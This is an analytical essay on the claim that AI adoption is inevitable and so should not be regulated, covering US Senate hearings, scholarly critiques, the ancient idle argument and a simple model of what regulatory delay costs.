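# The claim that AI adoption is inevitable, as an argument against regulating it

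## The claim and where it is made

The inevitability argument is that individuals and organisations will adopt artificial intelligence (AI) widely whatever governments do, and that laws to regulate or restrict it are therefore pointless or even harmful. Versions of the argument have circulated in legislatures, companies and opinion pages since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and brought generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) to a mass public.

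People who make this argument forecast that AI adoption is inevitable and conclude that governments should not regulate it. Some opponents doubt the forecast and compare AI with blockchain and other technologies whose promoters once promised equally wide adoption. Others accept the forecast but deny that the conclusion follows. Someone can expect AI in every office within ten years and still want its developers to be licensed, or expect most of it to fade and see no need for a law.

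### Adoption, regulation and restriction

Adoption means that people and organisations use a technology. A technology can be invented, developed and heavily funded and still find few users. People who predict adoption seldom state how much use they have in mind. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) cites a McKinsey & Company figure that around 78% of American businesses use AI for at least one purpose. That figure includes both firms where one team drafts emails with a chatbot and firms that have rebuilt their customer service around AI. Durable adoption, meaning use that continues for years after the publicity and easy funding have gone, is a stronger condition.

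Regulation is any binding rule on how people make, sell or use a technology. Restriction is the stronger kind of regulation, which bans, delays or limits a technology or some of its uses. The main forms of rule, roughly from mild to severe, are these:

- Disclosure rules oblige a company to publish or report something. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws of this sort for the most powerful AI models, on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, covers all three.
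- Liability rules make a company answer for the harm its product does. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wanted this for AI products that breach privacy or violate civil rights, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), the printed transcript of a September 2023 hearing.
- Licensing obliges a company to get permission first. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, from May 2023, Senator Peter Welch compares an AI licence with the licence for a nuclear reactor, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, calls it "a great analogy".
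- Limits on use leave the technology legal and put conditions on particular applications, such as medical advice or hiring.
- A moratorium stops an activity for a time. Nicol Turner Lee and West, in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, discuss the recent rise of moratoriums on the buildings that house AI computing.
- A ban has no end date, though it can have conditions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell asked for a conditional one in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*, from July 2023: the removal from the market of any system that breaks a set of basic rules, until its maker can show that it will not happen again.

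Wide adoption would affect different kinds of regulation very unevenly. A disclosure law does nothing if nobody uses the technology, and it matters more as use grows. The same is true of liability rules. A ban fails to the extent that people use the technology anyway. Licensing falls in between, because it assumes that somebody will build the technology and regulates only who may do so and on what terms. Limits on use apply to particular uses, and a forecast that AI in general will spread doesn't settle whether any particular use will.

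### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

The best-documented instances of the claim come from six hearings titled "Oversight of AI", which a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Senator Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, held in 2023 and 2024. Critics of the industry quote three remarks in particular from these hearings, but in the transcripts all three speakers go on to ask for rules.

Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, made the first in May 2023. "There's no way to put this genie in the bottle," he told the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and "there's no way to stop this moving forward". He then asked Marcus how Congress should form an agency. Minutes earlier, according to the U.S. Senate transcript, he had called it "obviously unacceptable" for Congress to do nothing. He cited the car as a precedent, an extraordinary technology that rid New York of its horse manure but killed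 a great many people, and that now has several federal agencies devoted to it. "There are more genies yet to come, from more bottles," Marcus answered, and gave machines that improve themselves as an example. His reply distinguishes systems that companies had already released from those that nobody had yet built, a distinction that the phrase "AI is here to stay" does not make.

Blumenthal's remark that July was about the pause in AI development that some experts had called for. He said "I don't think it's going to happen" and explained that the industry was in a gold rush with few law enforcers. He wanted more of them, and later in the same hearing he asked for "a cop on the AI beat". He opened the next hearing, in September, by predicting regulation: "there will be regulation. The only question is, how soon and what?"

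William Dally, chief scientist of Nvidia, whose chips run much of the world's AI, was one of the three witnesses at that September hearing. In his written statement to the subcommittee, *Testimony of Bill Dally* (Dally, 2023), he wrote that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". He argued that researchers publish AI algorithms openly, that anyone can send software across the world at the press of a button, and that many of the tools and models are open source. He added that no nation or company controls a "chokepoint" in AI development. From both points he concluded that regulation needs the participation of every major power "or it will not be effective".

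Of the three remarks, this one comes closest to the full inevitability argument, since it implies that rules made by the United States alone would fail. But Dally did not oppose domestic rules. His written statement said AI services in high-risk sectors "should be subject to licensing requirements", though in his spoken testimony he softened this to "could be" and "when necessary". His point about chokepoints was also disputed in the same series of hearings. In July Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had told the senators that the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment does contain bottlenecks, more so than software. Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest in the opposite view, because a government that believes in chokepoints will want to control chip exports.

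At the same hearing, just before Dally spoke, Blumenthal said Congress had to learn from social media, because "if we let this horse get out of the barn" AI would be even harder to contain. He thought AI could still be contained, while Dally thought it was too late. They disagreed partly because Dally was talking about published algorithms and Blumenthal about the products and companies that a law could still shape.

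### Leach's study of the hearings

Leach's paper is the closest study of how this language worked in the hearings. She covered all six, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of recorded testimony. Their subjects ranged from general rules for AI to journalism, election deepfakes and the testimony of industry insiders. She first made a table of the witnesses and the interest each belonged to, then sorted their statements by theme, each statement usually about three lines long. Two political theorists guided what she looked for: Steven Lukes, on power that works by shaping what people take their interests to be, and Langdon Winner, on how general beliefs about technology affect the way societies govern new machines.

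Leach found three beliefs that industry witnesses voiced often and senators took up. One is that AI has tremendous potential benefits. She noticed that qualifications tended to drop out as the claims passed from witness to senator. Altman spoke of tools that might one day help with climate change and cancer, and said that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the following hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's enormously productive uses.

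Inevitability is another of the three beliefs. Besides Dally, Booker and Blumenthal, Leach cites Altman, who described OpenAI's choice as one between releasing its systems gradually, so that society has time to adjust, and building something very powerful in secret and releasing it all at once. She grants that he never calls AI inevitable, but she reads him as assuming it, because both of his options end in release and he doesn't mention the option of not building the system. She calls the remaining belief "AI nationalism", the idea that American companies are building a technology that carries American values and that a light-touch, market-driven approach is the American way to govern it. She also points out that the beliefs are hard to reconcile, since witnesses presented AI as both unstoppable and so fragile that heavy rules would stall it.

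Leach gives what she calls representative examples but no counts, so readers cannot tell whether witnesses and senators assumed inevitability in a dozen statements or in hundreds. It is also unclear how far the industry dominated. Her abstract describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and at one point she puts industry's share at ten of sixteen, although the study has 21 witnesses. Her appendix labels eight of the 21 simply as tech industry and another five as partly or formerly industry, so her claim that industry dominated holds only if those five count.

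She is also openly critical of AI. She writes that the models copy and do not learn, and that the technology "will never live up to" the hype, a forecast as confident as those she criticises. That attitude probably affected how she read the senators. She concludes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation that slows AI or limits its makers' power. Yet at the May hearing Altman proposed licences for any model above a threshold of computing power or, as he preferred, of capability, and Blumenthal's framework included a licensing regime and an independent oversight body. Both men dismissed or ignored the idea of a halt. As Leach argues, the belief that AI was coming narrowed what they would consider, but they still considered substantial regulation.

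### Company heads and the fight over state laws

By 2025 the same executives were giving different advice. In May of that year Altman, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reported that they asked for a hands-off approach, and noted the change in posture. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, reported that Altman stressed that ill-considered rules must not slow American AI in its race with China. Two years earlier, Altman had asked for licensing, and Smith had told Blumenthal's subcommittee to "require licenses for advanced AI models". As far as their testimony shows, neither man had become more certain that AI would spread, so that forecast cannot be what changed their minds about the law.

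Lisa Su of AMD, who was arguing against export controls, gave the most common version of the forecast at that hearing. She said that if other countries could not adopt American technology, "there will be other technologies that will come to play", according to PBS. On this view, other countries will certainly adopt AI, and the only question is who will supply it.

Congress was meanwhile considering a measure that closely matched the argument's conclusion. According to Lawfare, a provision in the 2025 budget bill would have barred states from enforcing any law on AI models or systems for ten years. Both critics and supporters called this a moratorium, which was confusing because it would have paused the laws, not the technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the provision was unusual because Congress has typically put a federal rule in place of the state laws it overrides, and this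 provision had none. Senators voted 99–1 to strike it. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had co-sponsored a five-year compromise, turned against the compromise because it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

The fight continued into 2026. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* reports that the Trump administration has pressed Congress to override state AI laws, ordered federal agencies to challenge them, and pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. Little of the industry's public case in this dispute depends on inevitability. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported a debate in Washington on 1 December at which Matt Schruers, who heads the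 Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued for a single national standard. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said. He worried that conflicting state rules would cost small firms most and might drive some services out of some states. That worry assumes that law can reduce adoption, which the inevitability argument denies. The one prominent use of "inevitable" in this dispute describes the state rules. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Andy Jung (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom who wants federal oversight, surveyed a gridlocked Congress and concluded that "a regulatory patchwork seems inevitable".

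Company heads disagree about regulating AI, and those who oppose new rules have reasons other than inevitability. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in September 2026 that market forces can manage AI's risks. *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told a meeting hosted by King Charles that lawmakers should regulate products instead. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said the same month that people should not automatically see regulation as bad, according to *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing* (Gao, 2026). By October, Smith was complaining that milk is more regulated than AI, according to *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI* (Leong, 2026).

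The claim that AI is inevitable persists more in essays and speeches than in lobbying over particular bills. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a discourse analysis of texts by AI executives, identifies the idea that technology is the main or inevitable driver of social progress as one of the two they express most. It also describes how treating progress as having a fixed direction makes a call for caution sound like opposition to progress. The idea still draws rebuttals. In *The Myth of Inevitability* (November 2026), David Rubenstein urged states to protect their citizens from AI's dangers if Congress would not.

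### Inevitabilism

Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard scholar of business and technology, named this habit of mind "inevitabilism" in her 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Tom Renner applied the word to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in a short 2025 essay, *The sound of inevitability*. He explains that an inevitabilist announces that a certain future will come to pass and concludes that the only sensible response is to prepare for it. Renner considers this a debating trick, because whoever frames the conversation has nearly won it. The trick casts anyone who disagrees about the future as "ignoring reality", and it replaces the question of whether people want that future with "how will you adapt to this inevitable future?"

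He gives three examples. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta says that "we will learn to coexist with AI", the computer scientist Andrew Ng calls AI "the new electricity", and Ginni Rometty, the former head of IBM, says that "those who use AI will replace those who don't". None of them mentions law, and Ng's comparison would be of little help to an opponent of regulation, since governments regulate electricity closely. Employees hear Rometty's version. It addresses workers who can't decide whether the technology spreads, only whether to keep up, and an employer can repeat it as advice or as a threat. Teachers and students meet the same reasoning when a school treats AI as a settled fact and discusses only how to teach with it. The linguist Emily Bender, one of Leach's sources, complained of "defeatist, second-hand hype" in the title of a 2024 piece about colleges.

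Renner's essay is a complaint of under 500 words about rhetoric. He says he is not convinced language models are the future but offers no evidence. The trick he describes would be a trick even if the prediction that they are the future were correct.

The habit is not limited to the industry. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) looks for it in three camps that agree on almost nothing else. The paper uses the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared vision of a desirable future that science and technology will make possible. It examines one manifesto-like text from each camp and asks, among other things, how much room the text leaves for human choice. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents the accelerationists, who want AI as fast as possible. A text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute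 (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity, represents people worried about extinction. A text from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works on present harms to marginalised groups, represents the critics.

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that Andreessen, MIRI and DAIR all treat AI's future as fixed unless the world adopts the remedy each proposes. Andreessen expects prosperity as long as governments don't interfere. MIRI expects catastrophe and wants an internationally agreed "off switch". DAIR expects AI to deepen existing inequalities and wants communities to have the power to refuse it.

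One text per camp is a thin sample. MIRI's forecast is a warning, because it describes what will happen unless people act, and MIRI draws the opposite conclusion from the inevitability argument, proposing the strictest regulation of anyone in the debate. Of the three, only Andreessen argues that governments should stand aside. All three believe that AI is powerful enough to remake society and will do so by default. Governments share this belief. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 comparison by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as an inevitable and disruptive force. The four governments took that as a reason for the state to lead and intervene.

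## The argument premise by premise

Andreessen and the four governments that Bareis and Katzenbach compared began from similar forecasts and drew opposite conclusions about what the state should do. The forecast alone therefore cannot settle the matter. To get from "AI will spread" to "do not regulate it", a person needs further premises, which people who make the argument seldom state. In full it runs like this:

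1. People and organisations will adopt AI widely whatever governments do.
2. Rules cannot change what will happen whatever governments do.
3. Rules that change nothing bring only costs.
4. So governments should not regulate AI.

Anyone who accepts the first three steps, and agrees that governments should not impose costs that bring no benefit, has to accept the conclusion. The problem is in the premises, several of which are believable as modest claims but support the conclusion only as much stronger ones.

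### "Whatever governments do"

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that AI will spread whatever governments do in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay from Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way. They draw on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic, but they don't apply it to every technology. They accept that governments can hold back a technology with good substitutes, such as nuclear power, which competes with coal and gas. But they think governments can't forgo one that gives its users a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, and they count AI among these. They add that "regulating its use may be possible", and that delaying it may be too.

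With that remark they keep the inevitability argument's forecast but abandon its conclusion. The remark is also about whether somebody will create AI that replaces workers entirely, a narrower question than whether people will use AI.

Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, replied to Barnett and colleagues section by section in *Technocalvinism*. He complains that they narrow their claim midway, from technology in general to technology with a decisive advantage. He adds that nobody could refute the narrower claim, because its defenders can say of any abandoned technology that its advantage was never decisive. He is half right, since Barnett and colleagues offer one test that people can apply in advance, whether a good substitute exists, but none for how large or how quick the advantage has to be.

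Most forecasts of AI adoption are weaker than the inevitability argument requires. A steep rise in use is good evidence that AI will keep spreading if present policy continues. It can't show that AI will spread whatever the policy, because that claim covers every law a government might pass, including ones no government has tried, such as a heavy tax on computing power or full liability for every error. Supporting that claim would take a comparison of places with different rules, or an explanation of why people would get round any rule. A doctor who predicts that a patient will lose his leg if an infection goes untreated is giving a reason to prescribe antibiotics. Many predictions about AI likewise describe what will happen without intervention, but people repeat them as if intervention would make no difference.

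Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find the same split among people who expect AI to transform society. They put Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, on the strong side. In 1983 he declared a radical break in human history inevitable, and he thought the technical process behind it was "not important". They put the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the weak side. In 2009 he made a similar forecast on the conditions that present trends in technology continue and that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, turns out to be feasible. He thought both conditions were likely but not certain. A law can end a trend, so nobody can use Bostrom's forecast to show that a law would fail.

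The inevitability argument depends on a claim like Vinge's, that every path leads to the same outcome. Vinge later gave a reason for his claim in a 1993 paper for NASA, arguing that superintelligent machines would bring such an advantage that people would stop at nothing to build them first. This is the right kind of evidence, because such intense rivalry could defeat many different rules at once. But it concerns the race to build the most powerful systems, and is little evidence of whether a hospital or a school would keep using a tool that its government had restricted.

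### Words that change meaning between the steps

People often defend "AI is inevitable" in a sense that is nearly beyond dispute, then draw a conclusion that relies on a different, doubtful sense.

In *On Inevitability* (2026), an essay on superintelligence, Borretti points out that "inevitable" covers the entire future, over which almost anything will happen, including human extinction. Even if machines will surpass people within a million years, it doesn't follow that anyone should build such machines now. Borretti compares that inference to saying "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?" He suggests attaching a number to the word, so that "10-inevitable" would mean inevitable within ten years. This is useful for legislation, because a forecast for the end of the century has no bearing on whether a law that expires in five years will fail. For some kinds of AI, such as chatbots, the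 number is zero because they are already widely used.

The word "AI" changes meaning too. It covers both models that anyone can download, which are already on computers all over the world, and models that no company has yet trained. No government could recall every copy of the first kind, but Borretti argues that the most advanced systems are in a very different position. He says two companies in one city lead the field, spending hundreds of billions of dollars on slight advances, and the few people able to do the work keep moving among the same firms. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" he asks. He undercounts, since at least Google also belongs on the list, and even a handful of companies can be hard to govern if they are in rival countries. But a government can find them, which it could never do with everyone who has downloaded a model. The spread of ChatGPT therefore doesn't show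 that rules for systems nobody has built would be futile. Marcus made the same distinction when he told Booker about the genies still to come.

People also infer "we will use it" from "someone will use it". Some police force somewhere will scan crowds with facial recognition, but each city can decide whether its own police will. Jang, in *We can't regulate AI*, argues that lawmakers can judge such a system by its effect, in this case mass surveillance, whichever algorithm it runs. They can restrict or ban the use on that ground.

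The word "we" is just as ambiguous. Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2025), by an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, describes the version of the argument most people hear, that AI will shape the future whether you like it or not, that you must learn to use it or be left out, and that resisting it is as hopeless as the hand weavers' fight against mechanical looms. This is largely true for a single weaver, or for the employees who hear Rometty's version, so it can be sound career advice. It can still be poor advice to a legislature, which sets the conditions under which millions of people choose.

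The last slide is from the claim that AI will be used at all to the claim that it will be used on these terms. Two countries could have the same number of AI users but differ on who pays when a system makes a mistake, whether patients are told that software read their scans, what data companies may train on, and what chatbots may discuss with children. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, treats the wide use of AI as an accomplished fact but argues that its meaning will depend on the uses people design.

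Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize have a good answer to this. They think competition will settle the terms as well. In their example, a firm that wants rooms cleaned can give a cleaner better equipment or build a robot that does the whole job. The cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once. They conclude that AI which replaces workers will beat AI which assists them, whatever people would prefer. This may well be right where buyers compare only price and output, but law helps determine price. An employer who could cut his wage bill by hiring children doesn't do it where the law forbids it, and neither do his competitors. A rule that makes the owner of a cleaning robot pay for everything it breaks would change how many firms buy one, though perhaps not by much if the robots are good.

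### The Idle Argument

Greek philosophers had a name for the reasoning that there is no point in acting if something is going to happen anyway. They called it the *argos logos*, or idle argument, because anyone who lived by it would do nothing. Cicero gives the standard version in *De Fato* (*On Fate*). When you are ill, you are fated either to recover or not to recover. Whichever it is will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one.

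Cicero noticed that the argument works just as well without fate, as long as the statement "you will recover" has always been either true or false. *'Idle Argument' Essay* (2005) gives the general pattern that if an event will occur, it will occur whether or not you take a given action. If the event is the spread of AI and the action is passing a law, this pattern gives the first two steps of the inevitability argument.

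The ancient version, by contrast, was meant to embarrass people who believed in fate by showing that the belief would make every effort pointless. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed in fate, answered it in the third century BC. Cicero reports that he separated simple facts from complex ones. "Socrates will die on a certain day" is simple if fate has set the day regardless of anything Socrates does. "Laius will have a son, Oedipus" is complex, because Laius cannot have a son without sleeping with a woman. Likewise, the wrestler Milo cannot wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. In such cases fate includes the means along with the result. Recovery from illness is normally of this kind, so the patient's fate may be to recover *by* calling the doctor. The Blog of the APA's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019) gives the same reply, that precautions may save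 you, and if they do, then taking them was fated too.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reply "seems exactly right", though philosophers still find it hard to say exactly where the general pattern goes wrong. A plausible answer is that "whether or not" has two readings. *The Idle Argument* (2005) gives the example of a skydiver who reasons that if he will survive the jump, he will survive whether or not he opens his parachute. Suppose he does survive, because he opens it. Then it is true that he survives, whatever else we mention about that day, but it is false that he would have survived with the parachute closed. Only the second claim would make the parachute pointless, and the skydiver has shown only the first.

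Bledin, in *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals*, argues that many "whatever" statements are less unconditional than they look, since their main clause doesn't follow from them. This could happen in politics, where "Whatever Congress does, AI will spread" may be true of the four or five bills a speaker has in mind but false of a bill he has never considered.

The claim that AI adoption is inevitable needs extra care because adoption consists of human choices. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, calls the crudest form of fatalism, the view that the future will be what it will be whatever people think or do, "barely coherent" on its face. People can't adopt AI regardless of what they choose, because adopting it is itself a choice. At most, the claim can sensibly mean that people will choose AI whatever their governments do.

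That depends on whether AI adoption is more like the day of Socrates's death or more like Milo's wrestling match. Some adoption clearly depends on law. A hospital that wants software to read scans needs to know who is liable for a missed tumour, and it may wait until a regulator has approved the product. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a law article on the idea that countries must drop safety rules to win the AI race, Abiri (2025) reports that companies find that well-designed governance frameworks streamline their development and that unclear liability paralyses them. If he is right, AI may become universal in medicine partly because governments regulated it.

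A careful defender of the inevitability argument will say that it relies on ordinary causes, not fate. On this view, demand is so strong and evasion so easy that AI would spread under any law. This is coherent, and Chrysippus's objection does not apply to it. But it needs evidence about particular rules and uses, just as the claim that an illness will clear up without treatment needs evidence about the illness.

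Some critics of inevitability also make the mistake in the idle argument. Drago writes that people who truly believe their cause is inevitable need do nothing to bring it about. He observes that Marx called the revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to start one, and that Calvin preached predestination and worked tirelessly to convert people. Mechanize ends its essay by recruiting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago is reasoning like the patient, because automation might be certain to come through the work of those very engineers. But if Mechanize can bring automation forward by hiring a few engineers, it can't deny that lawmakers can delay it with a law.

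### From "will" to "should"

Even if most people would use AI under any law, rules could still affect every other aspect of that use. Booker's comparison with the car is apt. In many countries almost every adult drives, and governments license drivers, set speed limits, require insurance and set crash standards for cars. Kathryn Mueller, who wrote another part of the same guide as Jang, recalls that carmakers did not want rules requiring seat belts. Seat belts are now standard, fewer people die, and the industry has survived. Jang adds that in 1887 the US Congress required railroad fares to be "reasonable and just", which nobody in Congress needed to understand a steam engine to do. Governments made these laws because cars and railways had spread.

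Someone who believes AI adoption is inevitable can correctly answer that governments shaped the car after it had already succeeded, and that none stopped it. The example refutes the claim that governments should not regulate, but not the claim that a ban would fail. It is also awkward for supporters of regulation, because the United States began to require seat belts in new cars only in 1968, decades after Americans had taken up driving. An earlier rule would have prevented some of the deaths that occurred in the meantime.

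In everyday talk people often skip the middle steps and go straight from "it is here" to "we should accept it". A blog post, *two things that bug me about arguments that generative AI is inevitable*, calls this "moral surrender". The writer coordinates a university programme and dislikes generative AI, yet finds the inevitability argument compelling enough to have celebrated when the department hired an AI researcher. The writer objects that people treat the presence of the tools as outweighing every concern about them, without discussing those concerns. People who think the benefits are worth the harms should, in the writer's view, make that case, and in schools it would have to cover apps that produce fake nude pictures of pupils.

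The fact that something will happen does not mean that it should be allowed. Every large city will have burglaries next year whatever its council does, but no one concludes that burglary should be legal. Laws against burglary are worthwhile even though they do not eliminate it, because they reduce the number of burglaries, compensate some victims and express a judgement about the act.

A reasonable principle is that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. If a government cannot prevent people from adopting AI, then it has no duty to prevent them. But it may still be able to make adoption safer or slower, or to help people who lose by it, and the principle doesn't excuse it from any of these.

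Barnett and colleagues recognize the gap and argue the two points under separate headings, "Full automation is inevitable" and "Full automation is desirable". For the second, they cite cures that could extend billions of lives and unprecedented invention. They are right to separate the points, and doing so makes the forecast much less important. A government has reason to welcome full automation if it would do more good than harm, even if the government could stop it, while if it would do more harm, its inevitability is a reason to prepare early. *Human agency at stake*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that its inevitability is what curtails human agency.

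### What a delay costs

A simple model shows that a rule can have a large effect even if it only delays adoption. Mechanize's stream analogy allows for barriers that "only delay the inevitable", and many people treat such a delay as if it had no effect.

New technologies tend to spread along an S-curve. A few people adopt at first, then many do so quickly, and growth levels off as the pool of likely users runs out. Call the final number of users L. Now suppose that a rule shifts the whole curve d years later and changes nothing else, so that it reaches the same L in the end. Each eventual user starts d years later than he would have done and so loses d years of use. Between them, L users lose L × d years. If A(t) is the number of users at time t without the rule, then

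$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(A(t) - A(t-d)\bigr)\,dt = L \, d$$

which is the area between the two curves. The steepness of the curve drops out. With 100,000 eventual users and a delay of three years, the rule removes 300,000 person-years of use.

The curve's steepness affects what an observer sees during adoption. For example, one curve might reach half of its eventual 100,000 users in year 5, with a growth rate of 1 per year in the standard logistic formula, and a second might follow the same path three years later.

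| Year | Users without the rule | Users with a three-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50,000 | 4,700 |
| 8 | 95,300 | 50,000 |
| 10 | 99,300 | 88,100 |
| 15 | 100,000 | 99,900 |

The rule seems to have destroyed the market in year 5, when use is down by more than 90%, but it seems to have achieved nothing in year 15. Anyone who judges it by a single date will miss most of its effect.

Whether the delay is good or bad depends on what a year of use is worth. If each person-year brings $100 in benefits and $40 in harm to the user and others, the delay costs society 300,000 person-years × $60, or $18 million. If the harm is $120 instead, each person-year does $20 more harm than good, and the delay saves $6 million. The model counts benefits and harms the same way because the rule postpones both.

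A delay can also reduce harm permanently. If developers use the three years to fix a defect, and harm falls from $40 to $30 per person-year, the rule makes up its $18 million loss after 1.8 million person-years, or eighteen years of full use. On these invented numbers, the rule is worth having only if the technology stays in use longer than that. A one-time harm, such as job losses when firms automate, may be just as large three years later unless governments use the delay to prepare for it.

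Drug regulation has produced the best-known real dispute of this sort. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 tightened the US government's review of whether medicines are safe and effective. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recounts that critics have claimed ever since that the law created a "drug lag" and deprived patients of good new treatments. Their objection was serious, because a patient who dies in the second year of a three-year review never gets the benefit. But these critics thought the law had too large an effect, and few of them would have said that it made no difference because the drugs were going to be sold eventually.

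The model leaves out cases where a rule changes L, the final number of users. An early ban can drive investors away and lead users to settle on a substitute, which lowers L and makes the loss grow every year. A rule that makes people trust the technology can raise L. Other rules cause almost no delay. A duty to report incidents, for example, hardly postpones anyone's use of a chatbot, so d is close to zero and opponents of the duty need an objection other than delay.

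### Unstoppable and fragile

Leach found it hard to reconcile the belief that AI is unstoppable with the belief that heavy rules would stall it. Holding both beliefs also creates a problem for the premise that useless rules bring only costs. If rules cannot slow adoption, they cannot deprive the public of AI's benefits, so their only costs are paperwork and enforcement. But if they can slow it, the course of adoption depends on what governments do.

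The S-curve of adoption is one way to reconcile the claim that a technology is unstoppable with the claim that regulation could badly hurt it. A rule can leave the eventual number of users unchanged but cut the technology's customers in a particular year to a tenth of what was expected. For a start-up whose money runs out in year 5, that shortfall matters more than the eventual total. But this reply concedes that rules do change something, so the speaker now needs to explain why the delay is worse than the harm the rule would prevent.

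The more common reply is that AI is unstoppable worldwide, but any single country's lead is fragile. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and in the same speech he warned of authoritarian regimes that use AI against other nations. Barnett and colleagues say that any nation that chooses not to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind. These claims are consistent, because one country's rule can push AI development to other countries without stopping it. But then the rule has a large effect, and the objection to it is about who gains from AI and who loses.

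Abiri accepts the aim of national advantage for the sake of argument and asks whether deregulation would achieve it. He thinks this idea, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", rests on false assumptions, including the assumption that a lead lasts. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. If an advantage disappears within months, he sees no sense in giving up lasting safety for it.

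His evidence supports less than he claims. His figures make the lead look less valuable but also more fragile, because a country could lose such a narrow lead through a slow licensing process. They also date from early 2025 and measure how well the models perform, while a lead in chips, data centres or customers could last longer. Abiri has a stronger case when he questions how much rules slow companies down. He cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner inventions. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental law, and nobody knows how well it applies to AI.

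The argument that regulation would endanger a country's lead in AI applies mainly to rules on companies that build the most advanced systems and compete abroad. A rule on how hospitals may use diagnostic software, for example, binds foreign and domestic suppliers equally, and an American firm that complies with it at home can still sell whatever it likes elsewhere. The lead is also at risk only if one country holds back alone. If all the competitors held back under a common rule, none would lose ground to the others.

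### The repaired version

Opponents of restriction can drop the idea of inevitability and keep most of what made it attractive:

1. A restriction that a government could realistically pass and enforce would not much reduce the number of people who eventually use AI.
2. It would mainly delay their use, and push some of it abroad or out of sight.
3. The delay would forfeit benefits, enforcement and compliance would cost money, and the rules might protect large firms from small ones.
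4. These losses would be greater than the harm the restriction prevented.
5. So the government should not pass it.

Someone making this argument accepts that rules have effects but thinks the effects are too small to justify the drawbacks. The argument therefore doesn't depend on fate or on the claim that adoption will happen "whatever" we do. It also doesn't have to apply to every law, so someone can use it against a ban on chatbots in schools and still accept a duty to report accidents.

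The argument is strongest where a restriction is easy to evade, because careless people will ignore it while careful people obey. Suppose that five per cent of users cause eighty per cent of the harm and ignore a ban. The other ninety-five per cent would lose the technology's benefits, and the ban would prevent only a fifth of the harm. A supporter of the ban would have to value that fifth very highly. The argument is much weaker where only a few large companies can build the technology, as Borretti says of the most advanced systems, because evasion is harder.

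Some arguments against new rules don't depend on AI adoption being inevitable, and would apply equally to a technology that almost nobody was going to use. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, argues that technological breakthroughs tend to provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation that entrenches established firms, suppresses experiments and replaces general legal principles with brittle special ones. It recommends relying on the common law, the general principles that judges develop case by case, which can already deal with careless or dishonest uses of a new technology. The weakness of this approach is that courts usually act after someone has been harmed, and the harm has to be of a kind that a court can repair.

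The repaired argument is therefore only as strong as its fourth step, which compares the losses a restriction causes with the harm it prevents. The surer we are that a rule will not reduce adoption, the fewer benefits we should expect to lose because of it, and the more people an unsafe product could hurt. To use the argument against a particular licence or ban, an opponent would need to estimate how long it would delay use, how many people would evade it, and how much of the harm those people cause.

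## Whether technology follows a course of its own

Anyone who claims that AI will spread whatever governments do has to explain why so many different laws would all fail. The most developed explanations come from theories about technology in general. Scholars have argued for more than a century about whether machines develop and spread by a logic of their own, and those who think so have better evidence than critics of AI hype tend to admit.

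### What determinists claim

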